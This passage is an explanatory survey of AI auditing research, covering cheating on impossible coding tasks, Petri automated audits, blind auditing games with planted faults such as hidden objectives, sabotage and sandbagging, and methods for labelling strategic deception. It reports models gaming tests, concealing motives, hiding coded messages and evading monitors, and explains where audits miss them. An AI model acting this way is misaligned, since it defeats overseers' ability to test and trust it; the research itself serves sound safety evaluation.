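The first row shows how much the label depends on the wording of the task. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. These instructions conflict, so a model that passed the tests still obeyed one of them. The strict prompt gave the description priority, which makes passing a clearer breach. Even then, some models explained that they were preserving compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, so a pass is good evidence of the model's behaviour but weaker evidence of its intent.

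A model that cheats on 54 percent of impossible tasks may cheat on far fewer ordinary ones, where it can usually succeed honestly. For example, if it gets stuck on 10 percent of ordinary tasks and cheats on 54 percent of those, it cheats on about 5 percent overall. This calculation assumes that models cheat as often when stuck on a difficult task as when facing an impossible one. That may not hold, because models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks, and the ordinary tasks that a model fails are mostly hard. The calculation also leaves out cheating by models that could have succeeded honestly. Zhong and colleagues did find cheating on the unaltered benchmarks when they read some of the transcripts that an AI monitor had flagged.

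The known breaches are also useful for testing graders. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks, Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent and Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent. Evaluators need detection rates like these to correct a clean test record for failures that the grader misses, but the rates apply only to similar tasks and similar ways of cheating.

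### Automated audits with Petri

Writing adversarial scenarios by hand takes a long time. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of the work. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations, and Petri is now in its third major version.

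An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 of them, and users can write their own. In one, the auditor model plays a user at the start of a manic episode to test whether the other model will support destructive plans. The auditor invents the rest of the scenario, as in the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that if the tested model refuses, the auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a gentler approach. The tested model has no memory of the abandoned branch. An AI judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score. It also scores the audit itself, for example on how realistic the scenario was.

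People therefore choose which behaviours Petri looks for, while AI models decide how to test for them and judge whether they occurred. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends testing draft seeds on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily. This removes scenarios that never provoke misbehaviour, but it could also favour those that reveal the faults of older models. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary".

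In *Petri 2.0*, two auditors ran 181 seeds on each model and three judges scored every transcript. Anthropic reported no comparison of those scores with human labels, but it did report one for Bloom, a companion tool, now part of Petri, that measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

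With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The figure is also slightly inflated because it is the best of 11 on the same transcripts. Gupta and colleagues add that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably helped the models. The tool's developers supplied the human labels, so the correlation shows that the judge's scores agree with the developers' understanding of each behaviour. It does not test Petri's own judge, which scores other qualities in other kinds of conversation.

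Even with a reliable judge, an audit can miss behaviour that the auditor failed to provoke. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which they defined as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. They varied the auditor and the material it could consult. The table shows average scores for Grok 4.5, one of the tested models, over 20 audits in each condition.

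| Material given to the auditor | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| A real codebase | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| ImpossibleBench's abstract and the tested model's transcripts | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The same model appears almost entirely honest in one condition and very dishonest in another. Giving the auditor the abstract alone produced most of the increase in the last row, apparently because it gave the auditor a better idea of how to provoke cheating. When Slater and colleagues switched to seeds that described reward hacking in other words, the extra material no longer raised the scores. An evaluator who ran only GPT-5.6 Sol's audits without extra material might have reported that Grok 4.5 rarely cheats, because the search for cheating was weak.

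The fall in the middle row is harder to interpret. The codebase may have limited the scenarios the auditor came up with, so that the lower score reflects a weaker search. It may also have made the scenarios more realistic, and the tested model may behave better in realistic settings. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that real system prompts, tools and codebases made Petri audits much harder to tell from real use but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. Slater and colleagues reran those seeds with their own judges and saw lower scores in three of four pairings of auditor and tested model. With the original graders, the drop was not statistically significant. Their own three judges agreed only moderately, and they had no human labels to show which grading was better.

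Interpreting a low Petri score therefore requires an estimate of how many of the model's failures the audit would have found. One way to get this estimate is capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between the failures found by two auditors to estimate how many both missed. But auditors that work from the same seeds will tend to find the same failures, and the large overlap will then suggest that few remain. A second team would need to write its own seeds without seeing the first team's. A serious failure in a single transcript is evidence of a problem without any such estimate. Anthropic advises users to read the transcripts as well as the scores, and cites audits in which models tried to report their employer for the supposed wrongdoing of dumping clean water into the ocean.

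## Experiments on models with planted faults

The value of a clean audit depends on the audit's power to detect faults, which evaluators can measure on model organisms. A travel company could train ten copies of its flight assistant, each with a different fault, such as hiding baggage fees from first-time customers. It could then give the copies to auditors without saying what is wrong and count how many faults they identify. Because the company planted the faults, it has the ground-truth labels that natural faults lack and can use them to validate the auditing method. To apply the result to an ordinary model, it has to assume that auditors find natural faults about as often as planted ones.

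Researchers often run the experiment as a blind auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in the model and a team of auditors looks for it. An information barrier keeps the auditors from learning what the fault is from the first team.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an influential game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran. The planted fault was a tendency to exploit errors in reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 such errors, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further on invented documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning, to teach it that reward models make these errors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52.

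The model also exploited the other five. The only link between those five behaviours and the 47 is the documents' claim that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model's objective was to score well with reward models. The test therefore supports a label for the model's motive as well as its bad behaviour. Further training taught the model never to admit why it behaved this way. Whether such models count as deceptive, and how researchers use them to check a measure of reward-seeking, are topics for the discussion of experiments on motive.

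Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. All the teams succeeded except the one without the training data.

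The training data mattered because a very small part of it described the reward-model errors, and a team that found those documents could read the whole list. The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features people can interpret, and looked for suspicious features. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text about AI models with worrying behaviours worked equally well. The autoencoder did better when the search started from a symptom, such as a chocolate omelette recipe the model had written. Searching the data with that recipe found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they contributed to the model adding chocolate.

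A natural fault may not come with documents that explain it, and four teams are too few to give a useful detection rate. AI agents can replay a game many times, unlike human auditors, who can't replay it once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent solved this game in 13 percent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 percent.

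Auditing methods can give different results even on a close copy of the organism. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents but replaced the original reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The original model sometimes revealed its secret when asked to write the user's next message (1.2 percent of samples) or to complete a description of a misbehaving assistant (11.4 percent). On the replica, both rates were close to zero. A detection rate therefore depends on both the auditing method and the organism.

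### Fifty-six models with fourteen faults

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 model organisms for *AuditBench* to test auditing methods. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Six of these can come up in ordinary conversation: the model flatters the user, promotes itself, encourages emotional attachment, becomes increasingly peppy, defers to users who are wrong, or defends the dignity of inanimate objects. The other eight need a more specific context: the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, criticises regulation of AI, favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, invents citations about AI safety, fakes solutions to impossible programming tasks, writes reward functions with exploitable flaws, or hides coded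 messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document finetuning, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed to their planted behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues collected these confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the secret, and trained the models in one of two ways. Supervised finetuning (SFT) used the rewritten answers as examples to imitate. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) used them the same way, but also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.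 In an earlier write-up, Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO cut the confession rate from about 51 to 2 percent in models trained on documents and from about 9 to 1 percent in models trained on transcripts.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 settings it could chat with the organism and change the organism's system prompt, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if an AI judge found any of them correct. It audited each organism 16 times in each setting.

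| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the organism continues raw text outside a chat (helper model writes the prompts) | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the organism writes the user's messages (helper model writes the prompts) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the organism must continue an answer that someone else began (helper model writes the prompts) | 51.6% |
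| Any of those three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of Petri audits with the default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the organism's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the earlier write-up, the basic agent scored about 37 percent and the best tools scored above 50. The other four settings gave the agent different views of the organism's internal activations, or a different way to alter them. None did as well as the three tools with a helper.

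These rates are generous because each agent gets ten guesses. An agent that succeeds may have made nine wrong guesses, and an auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten without knowing which to believe.

The averages also hide large differences between organisms. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had SFT against confession, but only 22.2 percent of the time on models that learned from transcripts and had KTO. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent and the four groups are equal in size, so it must have averaged only about 31 percent on the transcript-trained models. An evaluator who tested it only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated its success rate. On the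 hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than the basic agent with no added tool, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### When a good tool doesn't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but did little to help the agent, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

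One cause was that the agent barely used some tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could force the opening words of an answer, it often chose words that the organism would probably have written anyway. The helper models removed this problem by running many varied prompts automatically, which explains why the same three tools worked much better with them.

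Other tools distracted the agent. Organisms with activations steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. With the Petri results, the agent identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the basic agent, but it identified concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the organism about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

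The agent also had to work out what the evidence meant. For a model that faked solutions to impossible programming tasks, the autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. For the model that became more and more enthusiastic, the Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Recognising a correct explanation is much easier than thinking of it, so a judge who already knows the answer will overrate a tool.

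### Games that include sound models

Every model in AuditBench's main experiment has a planted fault, so the results can't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none. Two other games included models without a planted fault.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to conceal it. A human researcher audited these and two benign versions using an automated auditor, which produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours.

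The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. The other two saboteurs' transcripts contained sabotage and even statements of intent to do it, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this. The benign versions had also become somewhat erratic in training, which made the saboteurs' scores look normal. The researcher caught the saboteurs by reading the worst transcripts.

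Five right answers out of five is encouraging, since coin tosses would get all five right only one time in 32. But five models are too few to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates precisely. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound, at 95 percent confidence, three catches out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 percent ($0.05^{1/3}$), and no false alarms among two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent ($1 - 0.05^{1/2}$).

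The auditors did much worse in the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means concealing an ability during tests. The researchers trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. They could label these models as sandbagging because a model that improves when it sees the password must have had the ability all along. They left the performance of three other models intact but gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

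After 160 person-hours, the auditors had missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three benign models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate detection rates from so few models.

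The games differed in how hard the researchers tried to fool the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues left the sabotage undisguised, whereas Taylor and colleagues designed both the faults and the benign models to be confusing. The same auditing method could therefore seem excellent or useless depending on who built the test models, and it is unclear where a natural fault would fall between the two.

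### Traces that training leaves behind

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones because the training that plants them leaves traces in the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. They ran both versions on the first few words of unrelated web pages, averaged the difference in activations, and translated it into words. For an organism trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they exaggerated this difference by adding it to the organism's activations, the organism answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

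An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without it did so for 39 percent, even though it could ask the models ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can do better on those examples by representing finance all the time. In support of this, removing the trace made the organisms worse at predicting their training data and made two of three better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces, so a method that relies on them might do well on organisms but fail on a fault that arose in ordinary training.

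Some model organisms reveal their hidden behaviour in ordinary answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined a second set of AuditBench models, based on the smaller Qwen 14B. Among 18,584 answers by document-trained models, 15.2 percent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although no instruction had mentioned either. In a sample of 300 such answers, 41 percent had nothing to do with the question, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. These figures imply that about 3 percent of all answers revealed the behaviour in response to an unrelated question. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 random answers would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one that did.

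Commenters on the Arcadia post turned such leaks into an auditing tool, which collects many answers and ranks them by how much more likely the organism is to write them than a trusted reference model is. They report an average detection rate of 73 percent on AuditBench, higher than that of any tool in the original experiment. But they point out that a future deceptive model would not have learned its behaviour from documents that describe it, so there would be no such leaks to find.

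### Damage to the rest of the model

Training a model to have a fault can also damage it in unrelated ways. Arcadia Alignment found that most organisms kept their scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the original models. One Qwen model always used its private reasoning correctly before this training, but did so only 56 percent of the time afterwards, and sometimes filled it with stray words in Russian or Chinese.

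An AuditBench developer replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without private reasoning, which probably explains this, and that the main results come from the Llama models. Another commenter argued that we should expect a model trained to speak in poetry to follow instructions less precisely. On this view, the organisms aren't broken, but their quirks are too conspicuous for a hard test of auditing. That seems the fairer reading of most of the evidence, but such conspicuous quirks are still a problem for anyone who wants to use a detection rate.

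Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found signs that damage to a model organism (a model with a planted fault) can make the fault harder rather than easier to find. They propose that developers check three things besides whether the fault is present: whether the organism keeps its knowledge and conversational ability, whether its written reasoning still looks like the original model's, and whether its activations reveal the fault. They applied these checks to 19 organisms from an existing collection and measured how well the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its next word, revealed the planted faults.

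| Score of the organism | Correlation with how well the logit lens revealed the quirk |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | +0.76 |
| Conversational quality (MT-Bench) | +0.61 |
| Naturalness of written reasoning | +0.58 |

The quirk was easier to read in organisms that stayed closer to the original model. The correlation was 0.58, but with only 19 organisms, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8. The organisms also share just three quirks, so they are not 19 independent cases.

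Wang and colleagues then trained new organisms with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Whether damaged organisms were easier or harder to audit depended on the bias. Among organisms with the racial bias, a refined version of the logit lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of +0.49). Among organisms with a gender bias, it revealed less in those with better conversational quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues stress that these correlations don't show that damage causes either effect. Because the correlations differ in sign, an evaluator can't correct a detection rate by assuming that damaged organisms are always easier, or always harder, to audit.

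### The same quirk, trained in different ways

The 19 organisms came from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the most careful comparison of training methods so far. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to make 61 small models, each with about a billion parameters, and planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. In AuditBench, some organisms may be easier to audit simply because they misbehave more often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting the training until nearly all versions of a quirk showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version.

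The versions still differed greatly in how easily four tools could read the quirk from the models' activations, and no ranking of the training methods held for every quirk, tool and base model. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, at least for the cake quirk, so the differences between versions were not just noise. Models were consistently hard to audit when the quirk had been worked into the data that the original developers used to turn the model into a chatbot. This method is closer to how a natural fault might arise.

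Another 96 models learned their quirks by imitating the answers of other models, mostly the organisms already trained. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained organisms but only 16.3 percent in their imitators. The rate was 5.6 percent for imitators of models that had learned their quirks by DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that this is because imitators learn the quirk from natural-sounding answers and are not trained on the peculiar texts that make quirks easier to detect in other organisms.

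Researchers disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes weakened the planted belief. Szablewski and colleagues ran eight comparisons with the activation oracle, and found that mixing made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made no difference in four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so, because it made the organism's written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They prefer averaging the organism's weights with the original model's. In one case, moving the weights a fifth of the way back to the original left the bias as frequent as before.

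These quirks and biases are all simple, and the models are small. A large model with a natural fault could be harder or easier to audit than any of them. But the experiments show that how often a fault appears in behaviour doesn't determine how easy it is to find, so an evaluator can't infer the detection rate for a natural fault from its frequency.

### The case for unrealistic organisms

For some purposes, a model organism need not be realistic. Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, distinguishes organisms that imitate how faults arise in ordinary training from worst-case organisms, which researchers make as difficult as possible to test a safety method. A method that catches faults harder to find than any natural one should catch natural ones too. Ward puts AuditBench in the worst-case class.

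The argument is valid, but it needs evidence that the model organisms are harder. A commenter called this assumption a "hope" and a poor way to think about security. Ward answered that researchers must have good reason to believe it in each case.

Whether a model with a planted fault is a good test depends on the auditing method as well as the model. AuditBench's models are a hard case for an auditor who asks direct questions, because they were trained not to confess, but they may be an easy case for one who looks for traces of narrow training. The sandbagging models have a similar weakness. Taylor and colleagues trained the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, and auditors couldn't catch them by reading their reasoning. But a fault that depends on a password may be unusually easy to remove by further training, which is the method that worked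 best. The result is therefore a fair stress test of reading a model's reasoning, but only weak evidence for retraining as an auditing method.

Even if a worst-case organism bounds the difficulty of natural faults, a method that fails on it may still work on those faults. The failure is useful, though, because it refutes any claim that the method always works and shows where to look for weaknesses. *On "Model Organisms"* compares AuditBench's models to laboratory mice bred to develop cancer. The mice are usually young and healthy and have one altered gene, whereas human patients are often old and have varied tumours. A drug that fails in the mice might still help people, and one that cures the mice needs a trial in people before anyone relies on it.

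### From a detection rate to a probability

Suppose that the travel company audits its real assistant and finds nothing. It wants the probability that the assistant is sound. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a fault before the audit, $q$ the detection rate for faults of the kind the assistant might have, and $f$ the rate at which the audit accuses sound models. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)}{(1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi(1-q)}.$$

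If an audit had a detection rate of 58 percent, the best in AuditBench, and could return a verdict of "no fault", which AuditBench's agent could not, a clean result would raise the probability that an assistant is sound from 80 percent to about 90 percent. This assumes that one assistant in five has a fault and that the audit wrongly flags one sound assistant in ten. Of 1,000 assistants, 200 would be faulty and 800 sound. The audit would miss 42 percent of the faulty ones, or 84, and clear 90 percent of the sound ones, or 720, so 720 of the 804 assistants with clean audits would be sound.

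The table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Faulty before the audit | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sound after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 58% | 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 58% | 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 22% | 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 58% | 58% | 80% |
| 20% | 58% | 90% | 49% |

A detection rate alone doesn't determine the probability that a model is sound. With the detection rate fixed at 58 percent, the probability that a model is sound after a clean audit ranges from 49 to 99 percent. An auditor could reach a perfect detection rate by accusing every model. If auditors accuse sound and faulty models equally often, a clean result is uninformative. If they accuse sound models more often, as they did in the sandbagging game, a clean result is evidence of a fault.

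Experiments on models with planted faults can't provide the prior probability that a model has a fault, because the researchers choose how many models to corrupt. They corrupted all the models in AuditBench, three of five in the sabotage game and two of five in the sandbagging game. The prior probability has to come from other evidence, such as how often similar training has produced the fault.

The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, but a model without a planted fault may still have faults. In the sabotage game, a benign model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. If an auditor had flagged the model, the researchers would have counted a false alarm even though the problem was real. The manufactured label shows whether a particular fault was planted, but the company wants to know whether its assistant has any serious fault.

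Organisms are best suited to measuring the detection rate. That rate carries over to the company's assistant only if the same auditors, using the same tools, would find the assistant's possible faults as easily as the planted ones. If the assistant's faults are easier to find, the measured rate is a lower limit. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest testing each method on organisms made in several ways and treating the lowest rate as the more cautious guide, though the detection rate for natural faults could be lower still.

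If the other assumptions stayed the same, the company would need a detection rate of about 96 percent for one clean audit to raise the probability that its assistant is sound from 80 to 99 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that an audit is that good, the company would have to test it on about 80 independent organisms and catch every one. It would still need a reason to think that its assistant's natural faults were no harder to find than the faults planted in those organisms.

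## Experiments on motive: labelling deception and changing what a model believes

A company knows what fault it has planted in a flight assistant, but it may not know why an ordinary assistant makes a false claim. If the assistant tells a traveller that the sponsored flight is the only one left, the company can check the timetable and still not learn the reason for the error. The assistant may have misread the timetable, picked up a sales phrase in training, or set out to mislead the traveller. Only the last is strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They concentrate on it because ordinary tests can measure habits such as flattery, whereas a strategic deceiver might try to defeat the tests. To validate a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples that people can confidently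 label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have them.

### From the stick insect to the poker player

Smith and colleagues distinguish levels of deception, adapted from a 1986 book on deception in animals. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything, and the insect cannot stop it. An opossum plays dead only when something threatens it, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude and would play differently against someone who never folds, and this is the only one of the three behaviours that counts as strategic.

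A single act rarely reveals its level. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably following a habit.

The same doubt arises with AI models. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and the monitor missed it. This could be a plan to conceal the reason for a decision, or just a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.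 Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell.

### Lies told in character

Researchers often obtain examples of deception by putting a model in a story. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who is the only person who knows about an incident at a facility. The President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described its own rigid posture and unblinking eyes, as a novelist might. MASK counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but the model may have been writing dialogue for a character who lies, without trying to deceive the user.

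Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. The larger and newer models judged most of the prompts implausible, but accepted a far larger share of a control set written by real users. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. Both questions invite suspicion, so the answers don't prove that the model doubted the story while playing the agent.

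*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a similar objection to a well-known test in which GPT-4 plays a trading bot, trades on an illegal tip and hides this from its manager. The experimenters supplied the role and the objective, so the lie does not establish that the model formed a deceptive aim of its own. This is a good reason not to use the test as a label for motive, but it offers less reassurance about behaviour, since a travel company also gives its assistant a role and a sales target.

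Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie because it gives its real name without the prompt. But Gemini still claimed to be Qwen after they wrote "You can stop roleplaying now", a sentence that almost always made it stop playing a MASK character. They conclude that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make the answer honest.

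Gemini might instead have been obeying its system prompt. The paper rejects this explanation because Gemini readily dropped the persona when the prompt had told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. This isn't conclusive, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end. An obedient model might therefore also drop the persona more readily when told to pretend.

### Looking for falsehoods instead of deception

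Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to ignore intent and look for known falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes are untrue. Every lie is a known falsehood, and known falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception. But the evaluator still has to find out what the model believes, including when it is playing a role.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated this by having Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They tested it on false claims that the person would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They measured belief with a probe of the model's activations, scaled so that a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. They also presented each claim as something the model had already said, replied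 "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. Finally, they tested whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training, which also instils the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
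| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the others. It concerns different claims, and its probe score covers denials and endorsements of historical atrocities while its other figures cover a wider range of topics.

Simple finetuning produced a model that imitated Darwin convincingly but usually gave up his errors when challenged, often while staying in character. Prompting alone also changed what the model said far more than it changed the probe scores. These results support treating ordinary role-play as performance. But the two measures gave different results for character training, which made the model defend false claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did but raised its probe scores less than half as much. Among the models with simple finetuning, the correlation between a claim's probe score and whether the model defended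 it was only 0.21. An evaluator who labelled known falsehoods with the probe would therefore often disagree with one who labelled them by challenging the model. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend using both methods, and accept that a probe may measure how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it.

Probes fitted only on honest answers have another ambiguity. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. The two are always opposite on rival trials, so if the probe scores a random trial with a true value of 1 above a random trial with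 a true value of 0 with probability $A$, it scores a random trial with a required answer of 1 above one with a required answer of 0 with probability $1 - A$.

For a Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival, $A$ was 0.006. The same result is a score of 0.994 for a probe of the required answer, so it does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe fitted on trials with both allies and rivals recovered the truth perfectly, though it also had about twice as many examples to learn from. Even this result is weak evidence about belief, because the prompt stated the secret value and the probe may have read a stored copy. A travel company would face the same ambiguity if it fitted a "cheapest flight" probe only on honest bookings, where the assistant always recommends the cheapest flight.

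### Written reasoning, trained liars and real tasks

Evaluators can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If an assistant writes that it will hide a fee so that the customer doesn't leave, the label is fairly clear. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for 2025 models, which struggled to deceive in complicated ways without writing out a plan.

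However, this method labels a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. Suppose an assistant deceives 100 customers and writes down its intent in 60 cases. A detector that only searches for such statements would match every label but miss 40 deceptions. The problem will grow if future models can plan more without writing, disguise what they write or reason in something other than language.

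Another approach is to train a model to have a known belief or aim and to lie about it. In Anthropic's auditing game, the model exploited errors in reward models and had learned never to admit why. Whether it counts as a strategic deceiver by Smith and colleagues' criteria is unclear, because training it not to admit its motive could have produced a fixed habit of denial. The evidence of strategy would be stronger if the model adjusted its story to what the listener already knew.

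Synthetic document finetuning has a related weakness. Researchers can't assume that a model believes the documents they trained it on, so they have to test the new belief as they would any other. Stewart Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that the method sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims. Testing is harder when the model has also learned to hide the belief, since it will give misleading answers to direct questions. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For instance, researchers have trained a model to believe that the user is a particular gender and never to say so, but the belief still changes its other answers.

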